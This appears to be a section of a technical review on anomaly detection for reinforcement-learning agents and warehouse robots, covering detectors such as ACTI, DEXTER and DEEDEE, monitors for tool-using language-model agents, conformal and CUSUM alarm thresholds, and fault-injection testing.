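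They train five of these autoencoders and then run the agent for another $M$ normal steps in the training environment. This gives $5M$ reconstruction errors, which they sort from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position $\delta \times 5M$, where the operator chooses $\delta$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 250th smallest of 5,000 errors. After deployment, the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors for a transition are at or above the threshold.

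Prashant and colleagues claim that this guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the detector would catch 95% of OOD transitions. They assume that the calibration errors are numerous enough and representative of training. But those errors all come from normal steps, so they directly show only how normal transitions score. If new normal errors follow the same distribution, 5% of them fall below the threshold, and a single autoencoder would raise a false alarm on the other 95% of normal steps.

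Deriving a detection rate from this requires assuming that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones do. At least 95% of the abnormal transitions' errors would then exceed the threshold too. This assumption fails if an autoencoder reconstructs an abnormal state well, and no amount of normal calibration data would reveal this.

Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens the detection claim. If the errors were independent, about 77% of normal steps would still raise an alarm ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), and an abnormal transition whose errors looked just like normal ones would be caught only 77% of the time. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false alarm rate. Choosing $\delta = 0.99$ instead would cut a single autoencoder's false alarms to 1% of steps, but it would also cut the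 guaranteed detection rate to 1%.

The detector may still rank transitions well. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. On rarely visited states in an unchanged environment, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.94. These results don't test the guarantee, which concerns a particular threshold.

### Forward and reverse models

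Some moments are hard to predict even in normal runs, so a large prediction error can have a harmless cause. For example, when a robot's wheels cross the gap between two floor plates, the outcome may depend on tiny differences in angle. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a detector called ACTI to deal with this, which runs each transition forwards and backwards.

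One network, the forward model, receives the state and the action and predicts the change to the next state. A second, the reverse model, receives the next state and the same action and predicts the step back. ACTI converts each network's error into a likelihood, using the size of its errors on normal data, and subtracts one logarithm from the other:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

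If a moment is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out.

But the errors caused by a fault can also cancel out. When the overloaded robot brakes from 1 metre per second to 0.846, the forward model predicts a drop of 0.20 and is wrong by 0.046. The reverse model starts at 0.846, predicts that the earlier speed was 0.20 higher, and is also wrong by 0.046. If both models normally have errors of the same size, $i_t$ is zero, as it would be for a perfect prediction. Real networks wouldn't be this symmetrical, but the example shows why ACTI needs to be compared with a forward model alone. The paper found no clear benefit from the reverse model in that comparison and recommends the forward-only version.

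Both versions then calibrate the result at each timestep. In the tests, 20 normal episodes supplied the usual mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of $i_t$ at step $t$, and the calibrated score is

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

Calibrating by time step prevents an alarm at a step that is difficult in every run. It requires step 300, for example, to correspond to roughly the same situation each time, as it might for a simulated walker that always starts from the same pose. A warehouse robot may be in an open aisle at step 300 of one delivery and already at the packing station by step 300 of the next, so the team would have to calibrate by place or by stage of the delivery instead.

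Finally, ACTI averages the last 20 calibrated scores, which would span two seconds in the warehouse. This suppresses isolated spikes but delays detection. If $i_t$ follows a normal distribution in normal operation, $z_t$ averages about 0.8. With an alarm threshold of 1.4, a single score of 12 among 19 ordinary ones would not raise an alarm, because the average would be 1.36. A fault that raises the typical score to 2 would push the average to the threshold after about ten steps, or one second.

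### Prediction with a memory

PEDM and ACTI predict from the current state and action alone, which may not reveal the weight of the box a robot is carrying. The robot's earlier movements provide clues. If it pulled away slowly at the start of the delivery, it will probably brake slowly too.

A recurrent network can use such clues because it carries a memory from step to step. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained recurrent networks to predict the distribution of each sensor reading from all earlier readings, without using the actions. To predict further ahead, the networks repeatedly take their own predictions as input. The score is the average absolute difference between the sampled predictions and the actual readings.

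How far ahead to predict depends on the fault. If a speed sensor's reading drifts upwards by 0.001 metres per second at every step, a prediction made from the latest reading is off by only 0.001, since that reading has already drifted, while one made from readings 20 steps old is off by 0.02. In the tests, drift was much easier to detect when the networks predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead. Most other sensor faults were easiest to detect with one-step predictions, and looking further ahead considerably worsened the results for a sensor that had failed completely. Predicting 20 steps ahead also means waiting at least 20 steps to compare the prediction with the actual reading.

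Danesh and Fern tested anomaly detection on seven simulated tasks, using four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the environment, such as wind or stronger gravity. They recorded 10,000 normal runs per task. Recurrent networks, which have memory, improved detection. In a swinging-arm task called Acrobot, for example, their average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a version that received a fixed window of recent readings instead. Changes to the environment were harder to detect than sensor faults. The recurrent networks reached 0.78 to 0.87 on environment changes and exceeded 0.97 on sensor faults in six of the seven tasks.

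The false alarm rate was about 10% of normal steps, which would be 300 false alarms in every warehouse delivery. Danesh and Fern say the rate has to fall by orders of magnitude. The rankings are also in doubt because Haider and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results. In their own tests with severe disturbances, the recurrent detector had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.67.

Memory could also hide a fault. A network that has learned to adjust to heavy boxes might also adjust to one that is too heavy, and then predict the robot's slow braking correctly. Its predictions are more likely to be wrong if someone adds the second box mid-run, because the robot suddenly stops behaving as it did a minute earlier.

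### Errors that persist

Single-step prediction can fail completely when a fault makes readings wrong in the same direction for a while. Nasvytis and colleagues simulate such faults with autocorrelated noise, in which each error partly carries over to the next step:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise, and $\phi$ determines how much of the old error remains. With $\phi = 0$, the errors are independent. Nasvytis and colleagues use $\phi = 0.95$ to illustrate persistent errors.

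For example, a parked robot's position sensor might normally have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best simple prediction of the next reading is the current one, and the two typically differ by 1.4 cm because both contain errors. Suppose a fault then makes the errors follow the formula with $\phi = 0.95$, while their standard deviation stays at 1 cm. Successive readings now differ by only about 0.3 cm. The prediction error has fallen, so a detector that looks for large prediction errors would rate the faulty sensor as more normal than the healthy one.

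A window of readings reveals the fault. Over ten steps, independent errors mostly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 cm, compared with about 0.9 cm for persistent errors. A robot with the faulty sensor may steer to the same side for a second or more, which makes it more likely to hit a shelf than if the errors changed direction ten times a second.

Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a detector that treats each sensor's readings as a separate time series. It computes hundreds of features from the last ten readings, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the features for each sensor. This method repeatedly splits the normal data at random values until each point is on its own. Unusual points need fewer splits because they lie apart from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all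 sensors to get its anomaly score.

In the main tests, the agents trained with independent noise. At a random moment in each test run, the noise became autocorrelated but stayed the same size. One set of tests added the noise to the observations, and another added it to the state. Nasvytis and colleagues also tried a time series with no agent.

| Test | DEXTER's AUROC | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
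| Bare time series | 0.83–0.89 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Noise in observations, CartPole | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Noise in observations, Reacher | 0.60–0.97 | 0.50–0.87 |
| Noise in the state, CartPole | 0.73–0.88 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Noise in the state, Reacher | 0.51–0.70 | 0.50–0.55 |

Nasvytis and colleagues also gave both detectors an alarm rule that adds up scores over time and allows false alarms in about 1% of normal episodes. With noise in CartPole's observations, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to detect the change, and PEDM took 79 to 199. A miss counted as the full episode, about 200 steps, so PEDM's high averages mean that it often missed the change. DEXTER also failed in some settings, such as in Reacher, where it averaged 197 steps when every second error in the observations was correlated and the noise was at the middle level.

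For severe physical disturbances in CartPole, however, PEDM raised the alarm within about three steps, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of detector may work best together. A warehouse could run both but would have to allow for false alarms from each.

For nearly every physical disturbance, DEXTER's AUROC was higher for the minor version than for the severe one. A detector that responds to the disturbance itself should usually detect the larger one more easily. These tests compared scores from before and after the disturbance within the same episodes, so part of DEXTER's success may come from ordinary differences between the beginning and end of an episode.

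### Two features instead of hundreds

Computing hundreds of features ten times a second is a lot of work for a small onboard computer. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, count 794 features per sensor in DEXTER and replace them with two, keeping the isolation forests and the window of ten readings. The first feature is the average of the window. The second measures how similar the latest reading $x_w$ is to the others:

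$$k = s \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

where $w$ is the number of readings, and $s$ and $\sigma$ control the scale and the sensitivity.

If a wheel turns at exactly 1 metre per second for ten steps, the average is 1 and all the differences are zero, so with $s = 1.5$ the similarity is 1.5. If the speed instead alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the average is still 1, but the latest reading differs by 0.2 from five earlier readings. The squared differences add up to 0.2, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ the similarity drops to about 0.55. The similarity therefore responds to a change in the signal's shape that the average misses, because the average responds only to changes in level.

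Neither feature measures autocorrelation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects it. Persistent errors, as in the parked robot example, make neighbouring readings more alike, which raises the similarity, and make the window's average drift further from its usual value. These two effects may explain the detection.

On the autocorrelated noise tests, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's with noise in the observations and about 0.1 higher with noise in the state. DEEDEE trained on 45 short episodes in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Its similarity feature needs tuning, and Aljaafari and colleagues used 100 additional episodes to choose $\sigma$.

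DEEDEE is weaker on many physical faults. On severe disturbances to Reacher's actions or from an outside force, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99. In Pusher, another arm task, it scored about the same for most minor disturbances as for severe ones, which raises the same doubt as DEXTER's results. Neither DEEDEE nor DEXTER receives the actions, so a robot that ignores a braking command can look the same to them as one that received no command. For a warehouse, DEEDEE is probably most useful as a second detector that needs little compute and catches drifting or sticking sensors.

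### Agents that write and call tools

Language-model agents trained with RL need a different kind of monitor because they produce text and calls to software tools. An agent that handles refunds may read a request, look up the order, check the rules and issue a payment. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run as an instruction followed by a series of steps, each made up of a thought (the agent's written reasoning), an action and an observation, such as a tool's reply. Steps may vary from ten words to a thousand, so there is no fixed list of readings to subtract or to feed into an isolation forest.

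One solution is to convert each step into a list of numbers, using a language model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) began by averaging these lists over a whole run and applying standard detectors, including an autoencoder and an isolation forest. Their $F_1$ scores stayed below 0.70. Averaging dilutes the evidence of a single bad step, which contributes only a twentieth of the average in a 20-step run.

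The next attempt trained a model to judge whether a run fits its task, so that a run about changing a password would be a poor match for a refund request. This raised $F_1$ to about 0.82. However, training on one format of run made the model worse on others, and the model ignored the order of the steps. Order can be crucial, since it may be wrong to pay before checking the rules. A third design therefore uses the steps in sequence.

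Liu and colleagues give up the idea of learning from normal runs alone. They began with recorded runs of good quality from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming, web browsing and household chores in simulated environments. In each run they altered one step, and a language model then wrote a continuation that followed from the error. The alterations were of three kinds:

- In some runs, faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call made the task fail.
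- In others, the agent still succeeded but repeated itself or took a pointless detour.
- In the rest, the agent carried on after the task had finished or become impossible.

This produced 63,484 runs, half of them normal. Liu and colleagues used them to train a language model with 4 billion parameters to report whether a run was anomalous and where it first went wrong. The model's $F_1$, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%, up from 70.4% before training. Finding the faulty step was much harder. The trained model identified it in 53.8% of cases, and none of the untrained models exceeded 10%.

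To test transfer, Liu and colleagues left the household tasks out of training. Detection on those tasks fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the share of errors located correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. Location matters because their proposed response is to return the agent to the step before the error and let it try again. If the monitor picks the wrong step, the agent may repeat the mistake or discard correct work. Some steps, such as a payment, also can't simply be undone.

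The result on new tasks is encouraging, but all the errors were of the three planned kinds. In the anomalous runs, a language model also wrote everything after the error, whereas the normal runs kept their original text, so the monitor may have learned to recognise differences in writing style as well as mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the labels in a sample of 500 runs, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

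The even split between normal and anomalous runs also makes the figures look better than they would in deployment. The trained model misjudged roughly 18% of the test runs. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, 1% of them anomalous, and the monitor misjudges 18% of both normal and anomalous runs. It would correctly flag about 82 runs and raise about 1,780 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. A trial on complete records from deployed agents, including their real errors, would be a much stronger test.

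## Setting the rule that raises an alarm

False alarms are an even bigger problem for the warehouse robots than for the company's tool-using agents, because a robot's detector produces ten scores a second and each one could cause a false alarm. The alarm rule determines how many of them do.

### From steps to runs

If 1% of normal steps exceed a fixed threshold, a robot that takes 36,000 steps an hour raises 360 false alarms an hour. The fleet's 4,000 daily deliveries contain 12 million steps, so the same rate produces 120,000 false alarms a day.

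Research papers often use thresholds of this kind. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* set the threshold for most detectors at the 95th percentile of their scores on normal steps, so they flagged about 5% of normal steps. This makes comparisons between detectors fair, but in the warehouse it would flag 150 steps in every delivery.

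A per-step false-alarm rate doesn't determine how many deliveries have a false alarm, because successive scores are not independent. With a rate of 1% per step, anywhere from 1% to 100% of deliveries could have one. If the scores were independent, a 3,000-step delivery would have less than one chance in ten trillion of having no false alarm. In practice, a rough stretch of floor may raise the score for ten seconds, or 100 steps in a row. If all the false alarms came in such bursts, there would be 0.3 bursts per delivery on average, and about 26% of deliveries would contain at least one. At the extreme, the score is high throughout 1% of deliveries and never high in the rest.

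The operator should start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. Twenty a day across the whole fleet is 0.5% of runs. If runs vary a lot in length, a rate per hour is more useful. For example, false alarms on 5% of five-minute runs are roughly 0.6 per hour of driving.

### Percentiles and maxima

Engineers can control the false-alarm rate per run by recording the highest score in each normal run and setting the threshold from those maxima. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so how the scores cluster within the run no longer matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the maxima and raises the alarm at the first score above it, so about one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm.

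Another option is to set the threshold at the validation maximum, the highest score on any held-out normal data. Mittag and colleagues did this for PEDM, the detector that compares each new state with 1,000 predictions, and it made the alarms very late. Part of the problem is that a single score sets the threshold, so more normal data can raise it but never lower it. One unnoticed faulty run among the normal ones could make the detector almost useless.

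The validation maximum can also be too low. If it comes from only five runs, the next normal run has up to a one in six chance of exceeding it, since each of the six is equally likely to have the highest score. With 999 runs, the chance is at most one in 1,000.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration extends this ranking argument to any false alarm rate. Suppose the warehouse has 99 normal runs that it didn't use to fit the detector:

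1. Take the highest anomaly score of each run.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

When a new run from the same conditions finishes, there are 100 maxima, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher. That is five ranks out of 100, so the false alarm probability is 5%, or less if there are ties. The argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores. In general, with $n$ runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the maximum with rank

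$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $r$ is larger than $n$, there are too few runs. A target of 5% needs at least 19 runs, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999.

The "+1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the formula selects the largest of the 20 maxima, and the false alarm probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. Without the "+1", it would select the 19th smallest, and the probability would be 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the percentile without this correction, so it calls its false alarm level approximate.

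The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the warehouse might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far the false-alarm rate for one set can be from this average. With 99 independent runs, the actual rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten, which for the fleet means 80 to 360 false alarms a day. With 999 runs, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%, and the warehouse completes that many runs in a quarter of a day.

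The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that any order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable. Steps within a run don't meet this condition. The robot's position at step 501 depends on its position at step 500, so shuffling the steps would produce an impossible path. A threshold calibrated on single transitions, like the one Prashant and colleagues use, therefore doesn't give a false alarm rate for a whole run.

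*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* proves the per-run bound for STAC, the monitor that adds up disagreements between successive plans. Because the sum never falls, a run that crosses the threshold is still above it at the end, so calibrating on the final sums is enough. The proof covers new runs only up to a fixed maximum length, so the bound is not guaranteed for an unusually long delivery.

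### Thresholds that change during a run

Anomaly scores may be higher at some stages of a normal run than at others. For example, a robot turning at a packing station is harder to predict than one driving down an empty aisle, so a single threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the station may miss a fault in the aisle.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore let the threshold vary over time. Both split the calibration runs into two groups. The first group is used to compute the average score at each step. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from this average at any step, and a percentile of these deviations determines how far above the average to set the threshold. Each run again contributes one number, so the false alarm rate still applies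 to whole runs.

This works best if the runs follow a similar timetable. Deliveries don't, so the warehouse would have to build the profile by delivery stage, such as leaving the shelf, driving and docking.

### How wear or a new site breaks the guarantee

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrate a monitor for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They smooth the scores over 50 steps and take the highest smoothed score of each run. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings or different operator behaviour can make new runs differ from the calibration runs, and that the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

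The effect can be large. Suppose the highest scores of normal runs follow a normal distribution, and mild wear, still within the specification, raises all of them by one standard deviation. The false alarm rate then rises from 5% to about 26%, or from 200 a day to more than 1,000. At a new site with a smoother floor, the scores might instead fall by one standard deviation. The false alarm rate would drop to about 0.4%, but a fault would have to raise the score further to set off an alarm.

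The calibration runs need the same variety as the fitting runs, and each new site needs its own calibration runs. Warehouse staff can also monitor the daily number of alarms. If the alarm rate should be 5% and runs are independent, the count should usually be between about 170 and 230. A count of 300 would suggest that something has changed, but staff would still need to find out whether the cause is a fault or harmless wear.

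Ward and colleagues suggest adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. The warehouse specification allows this only after a repeat of the stopping test.

### Adding up weak evidence

A threshold on single scores ignores how long a score has been slightly high. If normal scores average 1 and often reach 2, one score of 2 means little, but 20 in a row would be strange. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such small excesses:

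$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$, $v$ is its normal average, and $k$ is the slack, the amount by which the score may exceed the average without adding to the sum. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches the alarm level $h$.

With $v = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, normal scores of 0.8, 1.2, 1.9 and 0.7 give sums of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0. If a fault then keeps the score at 2, each step adds 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sum reaches 5 at the tenth step, one second after the fault began. A fixed threshold of 2.5 on individual scores would never raise an alarm for this fault.

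The reset to zero stops a long run of normal behaviour from delaying a later alarm. Without it, 1,000 normal steps would bring the sum to about −500, and the same fault would then take 1,010 steps to raise the alarm.

The slack has a justification in sequential testing, which tries to decide between two hypotheses using as few observations as possible. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fault raises their average from $v$ to $v + d$. The logarithm of how much more probable a score is with the fault than without it is

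$$\log\frac{p_{\text{fault}}(e_t)}{p_{\text{normal}}(e_t)} = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\left(e_t - v - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

CUSUM adds this quantity, up to a constant factor, at each step when $k = d/2$. The usual advice is therefore to set the slack $k$ to half the smallest shift worth detecting.

The documentation of SAS, a statistics package, describes choosing $k$ and $h$ by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long under normal conditions and short after a shift. The last column of the following table comes from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores with $\sigma = 1$.

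| Slack $k$ | Alarm level $h$ | Alarm at a constant score of 2 | Alarm at a constant score of 1.6 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | Step 7 | Step 15 | 14 seconds |
| 0.5 | 5 | Step 10 | Step 50 | 94 seconds |
| 0.75 | 5 | Step 20 | Never | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10 | Step 20 | Step 100 | 4 hours |
| 0.5 | 15 | Step 30 | Step 150 | 24 days |

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the robot would raise about three false alarms per delivery. Each increase of 5 in the alarm level $h$ makes false alarms roughly 150 times rarer and adds only one second of delay at a score of 2. More slack also reduces false alarms, but by less for the same added delay. The settings in the third and fourth rows both detect a score of 2 at step 20, but the one with more slack raises about 15 times as many false alarms and never detects a constant score of 1.6.

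Real scores cluster, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table says. It is safer to run CUSUM on recorded normal runs and calibrate the level on the highest sum in each. Nasvytis and colleagues do this for their time-series detector. They use half of the held-out data to find the average score and the other half to find the alarm level. Two details of their version need attention in a warehouse:

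- It has no slack. The sum then wanders upwards by chance, and further in longer runs. For independent scores with $\sigma = 1$, keeping false alarms to 5% of 3,000-step deliveries would take an alarm level of about 120, compared with about 9 for $k = 0.5$. Starting from zero, a score of 2 would take 12 seconds to raise the alarm instead of two.
- The published pseudocode resets the sum at zero in service but not during calibration. The sum in service can therefore rise higher than the calibrated one. For independent scores and long runs, this would roughly double the intended false alarm rate of 1%.

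CUSUM suits lasting faults better than brief ones, such as a single skid. It also can't detect faults from a score that contains no information about them. The CUSUM detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance, although several test faults were lasting.

To detect wear that develops over months, the warehouse could keep a running sum for each robot across deliveries, perhaps adding one number per run. A false-alarm rate per run no longer makes sense for this sum, because its value also depends on earlier runs. Greenberg and Mannor's method of resampling whole episodes could instead set the alarm threshold for a chosen number of deliveries, using anomaly scores in place of rewards. Its artificial sequences can start and end partway through an episode, as a real monitoring period can.

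### Why most alarms are false

As with the tool-using agents, most alarms will be false if anomalies are rare, even under a well-calibrated rule. Say one run in 1,000 is anomalous, the detector catches 90% of anomalous runs, and 5% of normal runs raise a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8%. On a typical day, the fleet makes four anomalous runs, of which the detector catches three or four, and the other 3,996 runs cause about 200 false alarms. Better detection hardly helps, because catching every anomaly would only raise the figure to about 2%.

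For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% of runs, with detection still at 90%. A conformal threshold for that rate needs at least 1,110 normal runs, which the warehouse can easily collect. Only tests with staged faults can establish whether the detector still catches 90% of anomalies at such a high threshold.

The result depends just as strongly on how common anomalies are. If a contractor has resurfaced the floor and one run in ten is now anomalous, two in three alarms from the original detector and threshold are real. An alarm therefore deserves more attention after a known change to the building, or when several robots raise one in the same aisle.

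### Graded alarms and a second detector

The alarm rule can have two thresholds to match the warehouse specification, which already separates "report, not urgent" from "urgent". Runs above the lower threshold, which would include 5% of normal runs, could just be marked in the log or make the robot slow down. Runs above the higher threshold, which would include 0.1% of normal runs, could require immediate action. The higher threshold would cause about four false alarms a day. If it still catches half the anomalous runs, about a third of urgent alarms would be real.

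An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous, so the anomaly score alone shouldn't decide which alarms are urgent. Any condition in the specification's "Urgent" column that the robot can measure directly should raise an urgent alarm, whatever the score.

Another way to cut false alarms is to require two detectors to agree. Römer and colleagues do this for policies that imitate human demonstrations. The first detector identifies unfamiliar observations using a network trained on successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy tends to be poor on inputs unlike those in the successful runs. The second detector samples many possible plans from the policy and uses entropy to measure how widely their actions vary. Each detector sums its scores over a short window, and the alarm sounds only when both sums exceed their own conformal thresholds at the same time. Römer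 and colleagues reason that a policy can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and that its sampled actions may briefly vary widely even in a successful run.

If an alarm requires both detectors to fire, it can't be more frequent than either detector's own alarms. So if each has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the pair does too, and the pair's rate is lower when the detectors raise false alarms on different runs. If each catches 90% of anomalous runs, the pair catches between 80% and 90% of them, depending on how many of the same runs they miss.

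| Rule | False alarms per normal run | Anomalous runs caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 0.25% | 81% | 24% |
| Both, if they always err together | 5% | 90% | 1.8% |

Two detectors that read the same camera will probably be closer to the last row, since a strip of glare may disturb both. It would be better to pair a detector that reads images with one that reads wheel speeds.

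Requiring both detectors to agree is a poor choice when they specialise in different faults, as PEDM and the time-series detector from Nasvytis and colleagues do, because the rule could miss much of what each can find. For such a pair, the alarm should sound when either detector exceeds its threshold. The team can keep false alarms within 5% of runs overall by calibrating each detector to 2.5%.

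## Testing the detector before relying on it

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anything. A detector that scored runs at random could also have a 5% false alarm rate. The warehouse team has to cause faults on purpose and count the alarms to find out what the detector catches.

### Causing the faults

The specification already lists the faults, in sizes that a technician can reproduce. The test should also include unusual but normal conditions, such as a load exactly at the 30 kg limit, new posters and a fire drill, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

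Engineers can introduce a fault by editing the recording of a normal run, or by causing it while the robot drives. Mittag and colleagues edited recordings for five of their nine faults: noisy, missing, shuffled and late readings, and a sudden shift in all the readings. They caused the other four in the simulator while the policy was flying the spacecraft:

- The engines sometimes repeated an old action instead of the commanded one.
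- Every movement became larger than normal.
- Movements grew gradually larger over 200 steps.
- Movements became larger only when the policy fired the main engine.

Editing logs to imitate a fault takes little effort, but it leaves out how a fault such as a delayed sensor changes the robot's driving. It fails completely for a stuck wheel, because if an engineer changes the logged wheel commands but keeps the speeds of a healthy robot, the log will show a run that could never happen.

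The change in driving can also determine which detector does best. Kernel density estimation had the highest AUROC (0.919) for the sticking engines, though it scored only how common each state was and had no model of what an action should do. The fault soon carried the spacecraft into unusual states, which the density estimate picked up. Mittag and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the method can identify an engine fault as such.

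The fault-injection software needs checking too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the study that introduced ACTI, ran its faults at zero severity and confirmed that the results matched the clean runs exactly. If they hadn't, the detectors might have been responding to the software rather than the faults. The study also warns that developers can tune detectors to a public set of faults, and recommends testing on kinds of fault the developers haven't used. In the warehouse, a colleague who didn't build the detector could choose a few faults and keep them secret until the final test.

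### Choosing severities without looking at the scores

A detector's result depends heavily on the size of the fault. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM, the detector that compares each new state with sampled predictions, on different sizes of the fault that enlarges every movement. Its AUROC rose from 0.608 when movements were 1.15 times their normal size to 0.927 when they were 2.2 times.

The ACTI study, like the warehouse specification, therefore fixed the severities before running any detector. For each fault in each simulated environment, it ran a pilot policy at many severities and measured the physical effect, such as how far the states differed from those in a clean run or how often the executed action differed from the commanded one. It then picked five severities whose effects were roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce.

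Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this procedure. In some, a higher severity setting produced a smaller effect. In others, the simulation became unstable or there were too few distinct levels. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The researchers had originally planned to require at least six common faults, but lowered this to four after seeing which combinations had passed and before testing any detectors.

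That was a reasonable way to avoid bias, but it made the main comparison easier. Late readings and faults tied to one action, the two hardest cases in the earlier benchmark, each failed in four of the six environments and so were left out of the main results.

The warehouse team can avoid much of this difficulty because its specification uses physical units. The team might test loads of 32, 36, 40, 45 and 60 kg and plot the share of runs that raise an alarm at each load. The plot would show the lightest overload that the detector reliably catches, which is more useful to a safety engineer than an average over all loads.

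### Repeating the test

If the detector catches a fault in all 20 test runs, its true detection rate for that fault could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of normal runs raise a false alarm, the team needs about 600 normal runs without a single alarm, which the fleet completes in under four hours.

Running one policy more times doesn't show how much results vary between policies, because all the runs share that policy's habits and use a detector fitted to them. The ACTI study therefore trained ten policies separately in each environment and repeated the whole process for each, with 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to measure the usual score at each step, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing. It counted each policy as one observation when calculating uncertainty, however many episodes that policy had produced.

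Many runs on several robots are enough to test the warehouse's current detector with its current policy. If the team also wants to know whether this type of detector will still work after the next retraining, it has to train several policies and fit a detector to each.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

A detector can appear to find a fault when its score would have risen at that moment anyway. Suppose its score is always 1 in the open aisle and always 3 near the packing stations, whether or not the robot is faulty. A technician triggers a fault just as the robot leaves the aisle for the packing stations. Every score after the fault is then higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, although the detector hasn't responded to the fault.

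Matched-time comparison prevents this. For each faulty run, the engineers make a clean run with the same starting conditions and random seed. They compare the two runs' scores at the same step, such as step 2,000, for every step after the fault begins. In the example, all the pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Scores commonly drift during a run. Römer and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores of their robot policies varied considerably and were often lowest at the start. In the LunarLander benchmark, drift nearly made a weak detector, Lyapunov divergence, look effective. This detector finds a stretch of a normal run similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores from before and after the fault, but only 0.539 when they compared scores at matched times. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935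 to 0.874.

They also tested for drift directly by labelling everything after step 166 of entirely clean runs as faulty. A detector free of drift should score about 0.5 on these false labels. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The ACTI study repeated the check in its six environments, and eight of its 15 detectors, including ACTI, separated the false labels. DEXTER, which uses hundreds of time-series features, did not. This weakens the earlier suspicion that DEXTER's results came partly from differences between the beginning and end of an episode, although the environments were mostly different.

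Drift can also make a design choice look more useful than it is. In a pilot with one policy and no matching, including the action as an input to the ACTI models appeared to raise AUROC by about 0.09. With matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010.

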